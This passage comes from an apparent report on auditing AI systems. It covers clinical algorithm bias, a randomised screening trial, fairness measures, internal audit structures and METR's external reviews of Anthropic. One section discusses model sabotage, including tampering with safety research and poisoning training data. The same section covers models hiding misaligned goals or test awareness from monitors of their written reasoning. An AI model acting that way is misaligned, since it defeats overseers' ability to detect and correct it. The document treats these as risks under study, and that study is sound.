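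Changing the model's target helped much more. The researchers trained new models on the same inputs. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The algorithm's manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the target to a combination of health and cost, one measure of the bias fell by 84%.

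New York's regulators called on Optum, the company behind the algorithm, to stop using it or provide evidence against the study (Fierce Healthcare, *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*). But in 2024, Obermeyer told a US Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms were still in use (*AI will transform medicine and the health care system*).

The same problem arises wherever developers cannot observe what they want to predict. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but the records cover only arrests. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that giving a model more information can make it worse in such cases. Two people may have the same number of past arrests when only one of them lives in a heavily policed area. If crime differs little between the areas, the person in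 the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence was more likely to end in arrest. A model that uses the neighbourhood as an input will correctly predict more future arrests for that person, and a user will wrongly infer more future crime.

One rule is to leave out an input if, among people who are alike in the other inputs, it is positively related to the stand-in for the true outcome and negatively related to the true outcome itself, or the reverse. The auditor can measure the first relationship from the data, but usually has to assume the second because nobody has recorded the true outcome. The auditor should state that assumption in the report.

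Obermeyer proposes that developers say exactly what an algorithm predicts, and that buyers have its accuracy checked on independent data, overall and for each protected group. He co-founded a company that offers such checks for free. His proposal requires no access to the model's internals, and it would have exposed the sepsis model's weakness and the cost algorithm's misleading label. Explaining a bias requires more information. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the cause of the cost algorithm's bias in 2019 only because they had its inputs, predictions and target, as well as the patients' later health.

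### Randomised trials: AI in breast cancer screening

The sepsis and cost studies compared predictions with records. This is a good way to find errors, but it can't show whether patients do better with a system than without it. An accurate alarm prevents no deaths if staff have already acted or do not respond. Wong and colleagues say their study was not designed to measure the effect on deaths.

A randomised trial assigns people by chance to get the system or not. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each X-ray. In the other group, an AI system sent low-risk X-rays to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas. The researchers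 then waited two years to count interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

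The difference between 80.5% and 73.8% is statistically significant. An earlier analysis found that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported screening led to more interval cancers. Its plan allowed the rate to be up to 20% higher before the researchers would count AI as worse. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI passed the test narrowly, since the upper end of the interval was below the 20% limit. The result does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer reports the 12% as a reduction.

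Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but led to only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of this difference. If it doesn't, most of the additional cancers would not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Finding them early may save lives later, but some may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The researchers plan to study later screening rounds, which should help distinguish these possibilities.

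An auditor can rely on this comparison more than on a retrospective one. If a clinic had introduced AI and found more cancers than in the previous year, the cause might have been older patients or a better X-ray machine. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody thought to record. The trial also tested radiologists working with the AI, whereas a test on stored images would have measured the AI alone. In a test on stored images, if the AI marks a spot that no doctor investigated at the time, the auditor may never learn whether it was cancer. The researchers had also fixed the main measure and the 20% margin in their protocol, so they could not switch afterwards to a measure that made the AI look better.

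Results from a randomised trial do not necessarily apply everywhere. This trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of X-ray machine and moderately to highly experienced radiologists, and the researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity. A hospital with other equipment or less experienced staff would still need to check the system locally. Trials are also slow. The researchers enrolled the last participants in December 2022 and published the full results in January 2026, by which time a developer could have replaced its model several times.

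If a full trial is too expensive, an organisation introducing a system in stages can draw lots to decide which branches or hospitals start first. Those still waiting serve as the comparison group, provided the auditor agrees on the outcome measure before the rollout begins.

### Competing measures of fairness

An overall improvement can hide worse results for one group, so auditors also compare groups. They first have to decide what to compare. Suppose that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and that 50 and 20 of them are qualified. A hiring tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in both groups. (The figures are invented.)

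| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
| Total selected | 50 | 32 |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 80% | 50% |

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Here it is 32% / 50%, or 0.64. A rule of thumb from US employment guidelines treats a ratio below four fifths, or 0.8, as a sign of possible discrimination, and New York City's law on hiring tools also relies on impact ratios. The tool has a problem by this measure, but not when judged by its error rates, which are the same in both groups. A third measure, the share of selected applicants who are qualified, suggests that the tool favours group B, because a smaller share of those selected from group B are qualified.

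No adjustment can remove the conflict as long as the tool makes mistakes. If q is the share of a group that is qualified, and the tool selects a share t of the qualified and f of the unqualified, then the share of selected people who are qualified is

tq / (tq + f(1 − q)).

If t and f are equal for both groups, this share must differ whenever q differs, unless the tool never selects an unqualified person. Even a perfect tool would fail the four-fifths rule, because it would select 50 people from group A and 20 from group B, for an impact ratio of 0.4. To reach 0.8 while still selecting 50 people from group A, the tool would have to select 40 from group B, at least half of them unqualified.

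The auditor must therefore justify the choice of measure by the claim being audited. If an employer says that qualified applicants have the same chance of selection whatever their group, the auditor should compare the selection rates of qualified applicants across groups. If managers treat every selected applicant as equally promising, the share of each group's selected applicants who are qualified matters more. Because the hospital used the score to direct help to the sickest patients, Obermeyer and colleagues checked whether patients with equal scores were equally sick.

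A practical advantage of the impact ratio is that the auditor does not need to know who was qualified. The other two measures require that information, and the records used to decide who counts as "qualified" may be a poor guide. Obermeyer and colleagues note that hiring algorithms often predict supervisors' ratings or past hiring decisions, which may reflect bias. If past managers underrated group B, more than 20 of its applicants may have been qualified, and equal error rates based on the recorded figures would hide unequal treatment.

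If the 200 applicants are a sample of everyone who will use the tool, the 95% confidence interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.45 to 0.91. With a sample this small, the auditor can be fairly confident that the tool selects group B less often, but not that the long-run ratio is below 0.8.

Wong and colleagues compared the second sepsis model's area under the curve by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those associated with each group's rate of sepsis. This is useful evidence about how well the scores rank patients within each group, but a hospital would have to check separately whether its single alert threshold misses the same share of cases in every group.

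### Audits without the auditee's cooperation

Outsiders can study how a company's system treats people even if the company refuses to share its records. In one method, an auditor submits pairs of fictitious applications that are alike except for one detail, such as a name that suggests a man or a woman. Because the auditor controls everything else, a consistent difference in the answers must come from that detail.

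Suppose that an auditor sends 500 such pairs to an employer that screens applicants with AI. In 410 pairs both applications get the same answer, which says nothing about a preference. In 60 pairs only the man advances, and in 30 only the woman. If the name made no difference, each of these 90 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time. (This example is also invented.)

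The auditor has good evidence that the hiring process responds to the name, but doesn't know whether the software or a recruiter is responsible. The method can also miss indirect discrimination. If the tool marks down applicants with gaps in their employment, it may reject more women than men because more women have taken time off to raise children, yet treat the two applications in each pair identically. To test for this, the auditor would need pairs in which one application has a gap and the other doesn't, and evidence of how common such gaps are among real men and women.

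Auditors can use test accounts to check services that adapt to their users, such as advertising systems and video recommendations. The auditor creates accounts that differ in one respect, such as age or sex, gives them the same activity at the same times, and records what each one sees. Some accounts should be identical, because even identical accounts often receive different content by chance. The auditor needs to measure this variation before attributing any difference to age or sex.

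Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier findings that online services showed women advertisements for highly paid jobs less often, and that searches for Black-sounding names were more likely to bring up advertisements for arrest records. They add that such outside studies can document a disparity but seldom explain it. An advertiser may have asked for a male audience, for instance, or the system may have learned that men click more often.

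Test accounts also behave less naturally than people do, and a company that detects them may treat them differently, just as a model provider might if it recognised an auditor's questions. Auditors can avoid these problems by asking real users to donate data. Volunteers might install a browser extension that records the prices or posts they see, or request their records from the company and pass them on. This shows the auditor what real people experienced, including the effects of years of past activity, which test accounts lack.

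With donated data, however, the auditor loses control over the comparison. Volunteers tend to differ from other users, perhaps because they distrust the company. If donated quotes show that older drivers pay more for insurance, the reason may be their age, their cars or their accident records. Donated data can also reveal information about people who never volunteered, such as friends in a volunteer's messages, so the auditor should collect only the fields the audit needs. The methods work best together because donated data can reveal a pattern, and matched applications or accounts can then test a possible cause.

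### Monitoring after release

All these checks describe a past period, so a deployer needs to keep checking. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals reported using predictive AI built into their patient records, according to ASTP, the US government's office for health technology. Healthcare Dive reports that 82% of the hospitals using predictive AI had checked it for accuracy, 74% had checked it for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored it after introducing it. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites lower figures from a study of 2,425 hospitals, where 61% had checked accuracy locally and 44% had assessed bias. Better-resourced hospitals were more likely to make these checks. A hospital that bought a model tested elsewhere may truthfully report that the model has been evaluated without knowing how it performs on the hospital's own patients, so an auditor should ask for the local results.

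Some warning signs are visible immediately. The deployer can compare each week's inputs with the training data and notice, for example, that a laboratory has started to report a blood test in different units. The deployer can also track how often the system raises an alert or rejects an applicant, and how often staff overrule it. If staff overrule a fifth of its recommendations in one month and almost none six months later, the system may have improved, or staff may have stopped checking. The auditor can find out by having experts review a random sample of the cases in which staff accepted the recommendation, without seeing what the system advised.

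None of these signals measures whether the predictions were right. The deployer needs the true outcomes to check that, and they may take years to arrive. Doctors can often establish within days whether a patient had sepsis, but the Swedish researchers needed two years to count interval cancers, and a lender may wait as long to learn who repays. A lender that makes 2,000 loans a month and counts defaults after 12 months will have made another 24,000 loans by the time it has full results for the first month of a fault. It can use missed payments in the first three months as an early measure, but it should use older loans to check how well these predict default. Otherwise it may repeat the mistake made with the cost algorithm and rely on a convenient measure that is a poor proxy for the real outcome.

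Even outcomes that are known quickly accumulate slowly when they are rare. Suppose a hospital has 40 sepsis cases a month, and its alarm used to catch 60% of them but now catches 50%. Chance alone can easily produce a difference of that size in a single month. The hospital would need about 190 cases, or nearly five months of data, to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline with an ordinary statistical test. A smaller hospital might need years, and would do better to pool its results with others that use the same version of the alarm and similar settings.

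The system's own decisions also affect which outcomes the deployer can observe. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so the only errors it can measure are loans it approved that weren't repaid. Some lenders could afford to approve a small random share of applicants just below the cut-off and track their repayments, which would show whether the model is rejecting people who would repay.

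In hospitals, an alert can change the outcome it is supposed to predict. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if, among other criteria, staff had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, which can turn a doubtful case into a confirmed one and make the model look more accurate than it is. An alert can also make the model look less accurate. If a doctor responds to a correct alert and treats the infection before any organ fails, the records may show a false alarm.

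Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates at the four health systems stayed in line with past rates after the new model arrived, which suggests that the model had not greatly changed how staff diagnosed it. A cleaner method is silent testing, in which the model scores real patients but nobody sees the scores. Wong and colleagues ran the old model this way after the new one had taken over the alerts. They would have preferred to run both silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts to care for patients. A hospital that has not yet switched a system on can test it silently first and keep the results as a baseline for later monitoring.

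## Internal audit: how a company checks itself

The company that builds or uses an AI system is usually the first to check it. Its staff already have the weights, data and usage records that outsiders have to negotiate for, but they may also have reasons to go easy on their employer. Large companies typically address this by separating the people who check from the people who build and having the two groups report to different people.

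### The three lines

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's global association, calls this arrangement the Three Lines Model. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes the lines as follows:

- The first line builds and runs the product, and is ultimately responsible for managing its risks.
- The second line gives the first expert help, and also monitors and challenges it. Risk, compliance and security teams usually belong here.
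- The third line is internal audit. It takes no part in the core operations, and it tells the board of directors whether the company's risk management works.

In the retailer's case, the product team would write the chatbot's instructions and correct its mistakes. The risk team would set the limit of 1 misstatement in 100 refund conversations and track the error rate. An internal auditor would ask whether that limit is sensible, whether the risk team counts errors correctly, and whether anyone acts when the chatbot exceeds the limit.

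Internal audit is independent of senior management and reports to the board, usually to its audit committee. If the head of internal audit answered to the chief executive, an executive who wanted to release a product on time could soften or suppress an awkward finding. Most companies listed on a stock exchange have adopted this arrangement. It is especially popular in finance, where banks also have staff validate models they did not build.

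A safety team that tests its own company's model is not doing internal audit in this sense, however good its tests are, because it often helps design the safeguards it tests, and its own managers may be making the release decision that its results inform. An internal auditor would examine the safety team's work, for example by checking whether its tests suited the risk and whether the decision-makers saw the results and followed the company's own rules for release.

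Schuett notes that people outside corporate governance use "internal audit" for any audit that insiders carry out. A company can therefore truthfully say that it audits its models internally even if nobody tells the board whether those audits are effective.

### SMACTR, an early procedure

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji and colleagues, 2020) proposed one of the first detailed procedures for auditing AI from inside a company. The procedure is called SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Auditors check a product against the company's own ethical principles before release, and each stage produces documents that a later reader can follow.

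| Stage | What the auditors do | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the system is for and whom it could harm | An ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who is involved in the system, and interview them | A map of those people and a record of the interviews |
| Artifact collection | Gather the developers' documents and note what is missing | A completed checklist, with the datasheets and model cards |
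| Testing | Try to make the system fail, and rank the failures by likelihood and severity | Test results and a chart of the risks |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree on changes | A failure analysis, a plan to reduce the risks, a history of the design and a summary report |

A model card is a short document that describes a model's intended use and its performance, ideally for each group of people separately.

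Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a fictional consulting firm and two of its client projects. One client, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. Even for a product that sounds harmless, an auditor would ask at the scoping stage what happens to guests whose smiles the software doesn't recognise. The model card should give error rates by age and sex. If it doesn't, the auditor can record the omission as a finding before any testing. Testers would then try the booth on a wide range of faces, and in the reflection stage the firm would decide whether to fix the detector, restrict its use or drop the project.

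Both projects are imaginary, so they show how the documents fit together but not how many faults the procedure would catch. The auditors would also have to turn the firm's principles, such as justice and privacy, into measurable criteria, as with the retailer's claim that its chatbot was safe.

SMACTR is designed for auditing a single product before release. A frontier developer may be training its next model while the last one is still under review, so it needs permanent auditors.

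### What to audit

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out the choices these companies face, starting with the scope of the audit. A model-level audit examines what the model can do, whether the company's tests measure this properly, and whether its safeguards hold up under attack. A system-level audit covers the controls around the model, such as access rights, logging, protection of the weights and incident response. A governance-level audit covers who may approve a release, what the board hears, and whether the company keeps its public commitments.

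Gomez and colleagues compare how quickly the assurance from each kind of audit goes stale, what it costs, and how much it holds up releases:

| Scope | Loss of assurance over time | Cost | Delay to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Fast | High | High |
| System | Moderate | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Slow | Low | Low |
| All three together | Slow | Highest | Medium |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and no one has measured them, but the reasons behind them are plausible. People keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards, and testing for them takes specialists, who are scarce. Logging and access controls change less often, and ordinary IT auditors know how to check them. Reporting lines change least, and an auditor can examine them mainly through documents and interviews.

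Gomez and colleagues warn against auditing only governance, which a company with a small budget might be tempted to do. They cite Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a large data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, but it had not patched known weaknesses in its software, and attackers exploited them. The other two kinds of audit also have gaps. A system-level audit can show whether the company would notice an attack on the model's safeguards, but not how often such attacks succeed. A model-level audit provides no protection if a thief copies the weights.

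The rating for all three together is the most debatable. Gomez and colleagues argue that when one layer weakens, controls in the others can reveal the problem or make up for it. That may make the company safer, but the auditor's conclusion still goes out of date once the company replaces the model.

### Who does the work

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm to do all the auditing, or combine the two. Employees know the systems and can follow a problem until someone fixes it. They also work within the company's existing security, so confidential information stays inside the company. But few people understand both auditing and frontier models, and outsiders may suspect the company of judging itself too leniently. If the company recruits auditors from its safety team, they may end up checking controls they recently designed. A cooling-off period, during which new auditors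 may not examine their former work, reduces that risk.

An outside firm can start quickly and has seen how other companies work, but it needs access to sensitive material and may not know whether staff follow the procedures they describe. If it also sells advice or software to the company, it has a reason to keep its client happy. A company can change its arrangement later, as the British bank Monzo did. It first outsourced all of its internal audit, then shared the work with outsiders, and by 2024 did most of it in-house.

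Gomez and colleagues favour sharing audits between employees and outside specialists. A chief audit executive employed by the company plans the audits and brings in specialists where needed, while the most sensitive evidence can stay with employees. Keeping it there protects secrets better but makes the specialists somewhat less independent, because they have to rely partly on what those employees tell them.

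### How often to audit

Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years, and low-risk areas every two to three. The IIA requires auditors to reassess the risks behind their plan at least annually and recommends a review every quarter. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days. A developer that released models at that rate and audited once a year would examine about one release in three.

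A serious fault can begin and end between two annual audits. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters over eleven months. An auditor who came just before this period and again a year later would have found the filters working both times. An automated daily check that the filters were on would have been a better control.

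Gomez and colleagues recommend continuous auditing mainly for system-level controls, where software can collect the evidence without taking up much staff time, although someone still has to audit the software. For sudden problems, such as a new kind of attack, they suggest a rapid review of six to eight weeks that gives only limited assurance. They would reserve quarterly audits for the riskiest areas or the period after a serious incident. Every audit takes time from the people under review, and at a frontier developer these are often the safety staff who would otherwise be fixing the problems.

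### What the auditors may see

Under professional standards, internal auditors should have unrestricted access to everything they need. At a frontier developer, this conflicts with the need to prevent leaks. Gomez and colleagues divide the evidence into four types:

- Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows who is supposed to be responsible. It is the least sensitive.
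- Procedural information, such as system documentation and test methods, shows how the controls are meant to work. An attacker could use it to get around them.
- Operational information, such as interviews and incident records, shows how staff behave in practice.
- Technical information, such as weights, logs and test results, shows how the model and its controls perform. It is the most sensitive.

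An auditor who has only structural and procedural information can judge whether a control is well designed but not whether it works. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Boeing's 737 MAX, where auditors found that staff had systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

To reduce the risk of leaks without refusing access, the company can let auditors work in a clean room, a secure environment from which they can't take data, or give them monitored access for a limited time. Similarly, OpenAI gave an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, temporary, rate-limited access to the written reasoning of two models. If even this is too risky, Gomez and colleagues want the auditor to offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects the conclusion.

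### What the EU asks of boards, and what companies do

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and helps developers comply with the AI Act. According to Gomez and colleagues, Commitment 8 requires signatories to decide and document who is responsible for assessing how they identify, reduce and monitor systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The results of this assessment must go to the board or an equivalent body, which is responsible for oversight.

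The Code does not prescribe how a company organises this assessment. An internal audit department or an outside firm could do it. Its usefulness to the board will depend on how independent the assessors are and how much they can see, and the company has considerable freedom over both.

In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found that frontier developers mostly sought assurance on narrow technical questions, by commissioning outside tests of particular dangerous abilities and obtaining security certificates. There was little evidence that anyone checked the companies' governance as a whole or whether they followed their own safety frameworks. Models that staff used internally before release also received little outside scrutiny. These findings rely on what companies have made public, so some may have internal auditors whose work they do not discuss, though undisclosed audits cannot reassure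 outsiders.

### Strengths, weaknesses and safeguards

The strongest argument for internal audit is that insiders can examine a model during development, when the company can still change the training data, add a safeguard or postpone the release. An outsider who arrives a few weeks before launch may find the same faults, but by then they are much more expensive to fix. Internal auditors can also return months later to check whether a fix still works.

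Schuett writes that internal auditors can give the board a more accurate picture than it gets from managers, and can serve as a contact for whistleblowers. Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though well-run companies may simply be more likely to invest in good auditors.

Internal auditors depend on the company for their careers. They may hesitate to delay a launch that their colleagues have worked on for a year, particularly if they own company shares. The usual safeguards are reporting directly to the board and pay that does not depend on releasing models. Schuett warns that senior management can still capture the audit function. Reporting to the board also helps little if the board defers to a powerful founder.

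Shared blind spots are harder to deal with, because even an honest auditor may accept the same mistaken assumption as everyone else at the company. Changing who the auditor reports to does not solve this. Outside specialists are more likely to help, since they may ask insiders to explain something they consider settled.

Internal auditors can do little to persuade the public, who seldom see their reports. Companies can publish a summary or invite an outside body to review the same evidence. Anthropic invited an outside review in 2025, which makes it possible to compare internal and external conclusions about the same case.

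### Two reviews of one report

In October 2025, Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It defined sabotage as "misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". The company examined nine ways this might happen, such as a model tampering with safety research or poisoning its successors' training data. It concluded that the risk was very low, though not negligible, mainly because Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

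In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) said that the work on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report had taken about six months and involved gathering information from hundreds of people. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, represented by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, then reviewed the report, as did METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. METR published its findings in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

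| | Stress-Testing Team | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Relation to Anthropic | Employees in a separate team from the authors | Outside body with no financial relationship |
| Access | The same information as the authors | The unredacted report, some internal evidence, written answers and calls with staff |
| Conclusion | Agreed that the risk was very low | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| Disagreements | Some of the report's framing | Three significant issues and nine minor ones |

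The Stress-Testing Team resembles internal audit because it checked work that others had done. Bowman calls it independent but does not mention a reporting line to the board, so it may not meet Schuett's definition.

METR had to ask Anthropic for much of its evidence. It sent the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. To check for misrepresentation, it then tried to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Before publication, it had completed only one such interview and found no substantial inconsistencies. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the company had scaled up training between models.

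If training penalises a model for writing down harmful thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out of its written reasoning and still act on them, so anyone monitoring that reasoning would miss the warning. Anthropic first told METR that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic says it discovered "internal miscommunications" on the subject only because of METR's questions.

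Bowman says the Stress-Testing Team had the same information as the authors, so it didn't lack access. We can't tell from one episode how often insiders miss such things, but this is a good example of a shared blind spot. It also shows how much an outside review may depend on the company's good faith, since METR learned of the mistake from Anthropic's corrected answer.

METR raised three significant issues with the strength of the argument. It thought Opus 4 might have learned to hide misaligned goals without reasoning about them in writing, and might also recognise tests without showing this in its written reasoning. Anthropic also had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR raised a more minor issue with Anthropic's auditing games, which it considered weak evidence because the planted faults were broad and easy to trigger.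 It still accepted the conclusion, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

The two sides had disagreed more than the published reviews show. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and Anthropic addressed many of them before publication. Bowman and colleagues (2025) say in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that they largely agreed with both reviews but did not endorse every concern, and that more time might have settled some of the remaining disputes.

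The two favourable verdicts are also not fully independent. METR had read a draft of the internal review, and both groups relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic supplied. Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic could check METR's text before publication, although METR says the company changed nothing.

Anthropic planned a similar combination of internal and external reviewers for its 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the external reviewer METR accepted another of the company's conclusions only because of additional evidence, and said it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone.

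## External audit: independence, access and what outside auditors have found

An outside auditor can question what a company's own staff take for granted. METR's questions about the 2025 sabotage report led Anthropic to find a mistake that its internal reviewers had missed. But a frontier developer usually decides whether to let an auditor in, which records to show and how much of the result the public may read. An auditor can be independent in one of these respects but not another, so judging an audit's independence requires knowing who paid for it, who set the questions and who approved the text.

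METR's work in 2026 is the best evidence of how external auditing happens in practice, because METR has usually published the terms of its access with its findings.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most kinds of audit, the audited organisation pays. This puts the cost on the party that benefits from a good report, but it also gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. A company that also chooses its auditor can shop around for a favourable report. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each audit firm has a 10% chance of wrongly passing a faulty system. If a company with a faulty system hires five firms, and the firms make their mistakes independently, it has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting at least one favourable report. It can then publish that report and withhold the others, even though all five firms may have been honest.

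Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that prevent this kind of shopping, and compulsory disclosure of financial relationships between auditor and auditee. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. For example, developers could pay into a common fund that a third party uses to hire and assign auditors.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large online platforms pay for their own annual audits, but the Act restricts whom they can hire. The audit firm must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result.

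METR avoids the problem of fees by not charging any. In 2026 its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, the units in which Anthropic sells the use of its models. It used them mostly for data analysis.

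Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that tokens are worth cash, so an evaluator that accepts millions of dollars' worth of them isn't financially independent. Tokens that METR uses to examine Anthropic's own data are closer to access than to income, since METR can't pay salaries with them. The objection is stronger for tokens that support METR's other research, because Anthropic could then withdraw something METR needs for work unrelated to the audit.

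### Grants, friendships and job offers

Gyges also traces METR's grants to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI whose main backers are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. It also funded a programme at RAND, a research institute, that recently gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that this money was always likely to end up at METR but concedes that this can't be proved. A grant that passes through another institute gives the original donor little control over what METR writes, so this is the weaker part of the case.

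The social ties are better documented, because METR disclosed them itself. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic, and suggests that it hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. The review would be cheap compared with the audits, and it would resolve doubts about conflicts of interest that METR's own assurances cannot.

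The prospect of a job at the audited company creates a similar conflict. During the eleven-week assessment, one member of METR's team had been in talks with Anthropic about a role and declined an offer. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. A reviewer can catch a slanted analysis but is less likely to notice a question that the first person never asked. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction. Such a rule would prevent an auditor from going straight from an assessment to a job at the company.

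Few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them, and many of those who do have worked at the same few organisations. A strict rule against personal ties might leave an auditor with nobody competent to send. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among its requirements for evaluators. It defines independence partly as holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally, so this part of the definition doesn't rule out friendships. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and has held early discussions with Hugging Face. A large consultancy such as Accenture may have other business with the companies it evaluates, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose that kind of relationship.

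### Who sets the questions

An auditor with no conflict of interest may still answer only the questions the company prefers. The plan for the eleven-week assessment included a check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. Brundage and colleagues list the allocation of computing power among the things a frontier auditor should see. Readers know that the check is missing, but they can't tell whether the result would have embarrassed the company.

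The company being audited may also write the criteria. METR has judged Anthropic's models against warning thresholds that Anthropic set. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes since the previous edition. A company can have good reasons to revise a threshold, for instance if the old one was too vague to apply. An auditor can guard against self-serving changes by reporting the result under both the old and the new wording.

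Finally, the company can limit the evidence reviewers see. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. A reviewer who has only the report can find gaps in its argument but cannot check whether its factual claims are true.

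### Who can stop publication

Jurkovic and colleagues worked under an agreement that let Anthropic veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments and kept all their conclusions. But if a company uses a veto, outsiders may never learn that the review existed. Readers therefore can't tell from published reviews how many unfavourable ones the company stopped.

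METR negotiated better terms in one respect for a pilot exercise that ran from February to March 2026. The four participants, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had no right to approve the public report. However, each could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then left.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses the other compromises. METR let companies redact or anonymise information about themselves, seldom pushed back, and mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions and says it made these choices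 partly to keep good working relationships. Discouraging comparisons hurt readers the most, since a customer or regulator would want to know which of the four companies had the weakest controls.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced new terms for METR. Сизов reports that the company gave up its veto and may demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may tell the public what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR considers the removal justified, without revealing the material itself.

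The eleven-week assessment came out three weeks later under a broader rule, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. These redactions show how much a company may remove when the agreement allows it, but they are not a fair test of the narrower rule.

### How auditors get in without letting secrets out

Some of a company's information would help attackers or competitors if it leaked. Anthropic says this is why it shows evidence to evaluators and has them publish reasoned conclusions. The practical question is how an auditor can see enough to reach a sound conclusion and explain it to people who can't see the same evidence.

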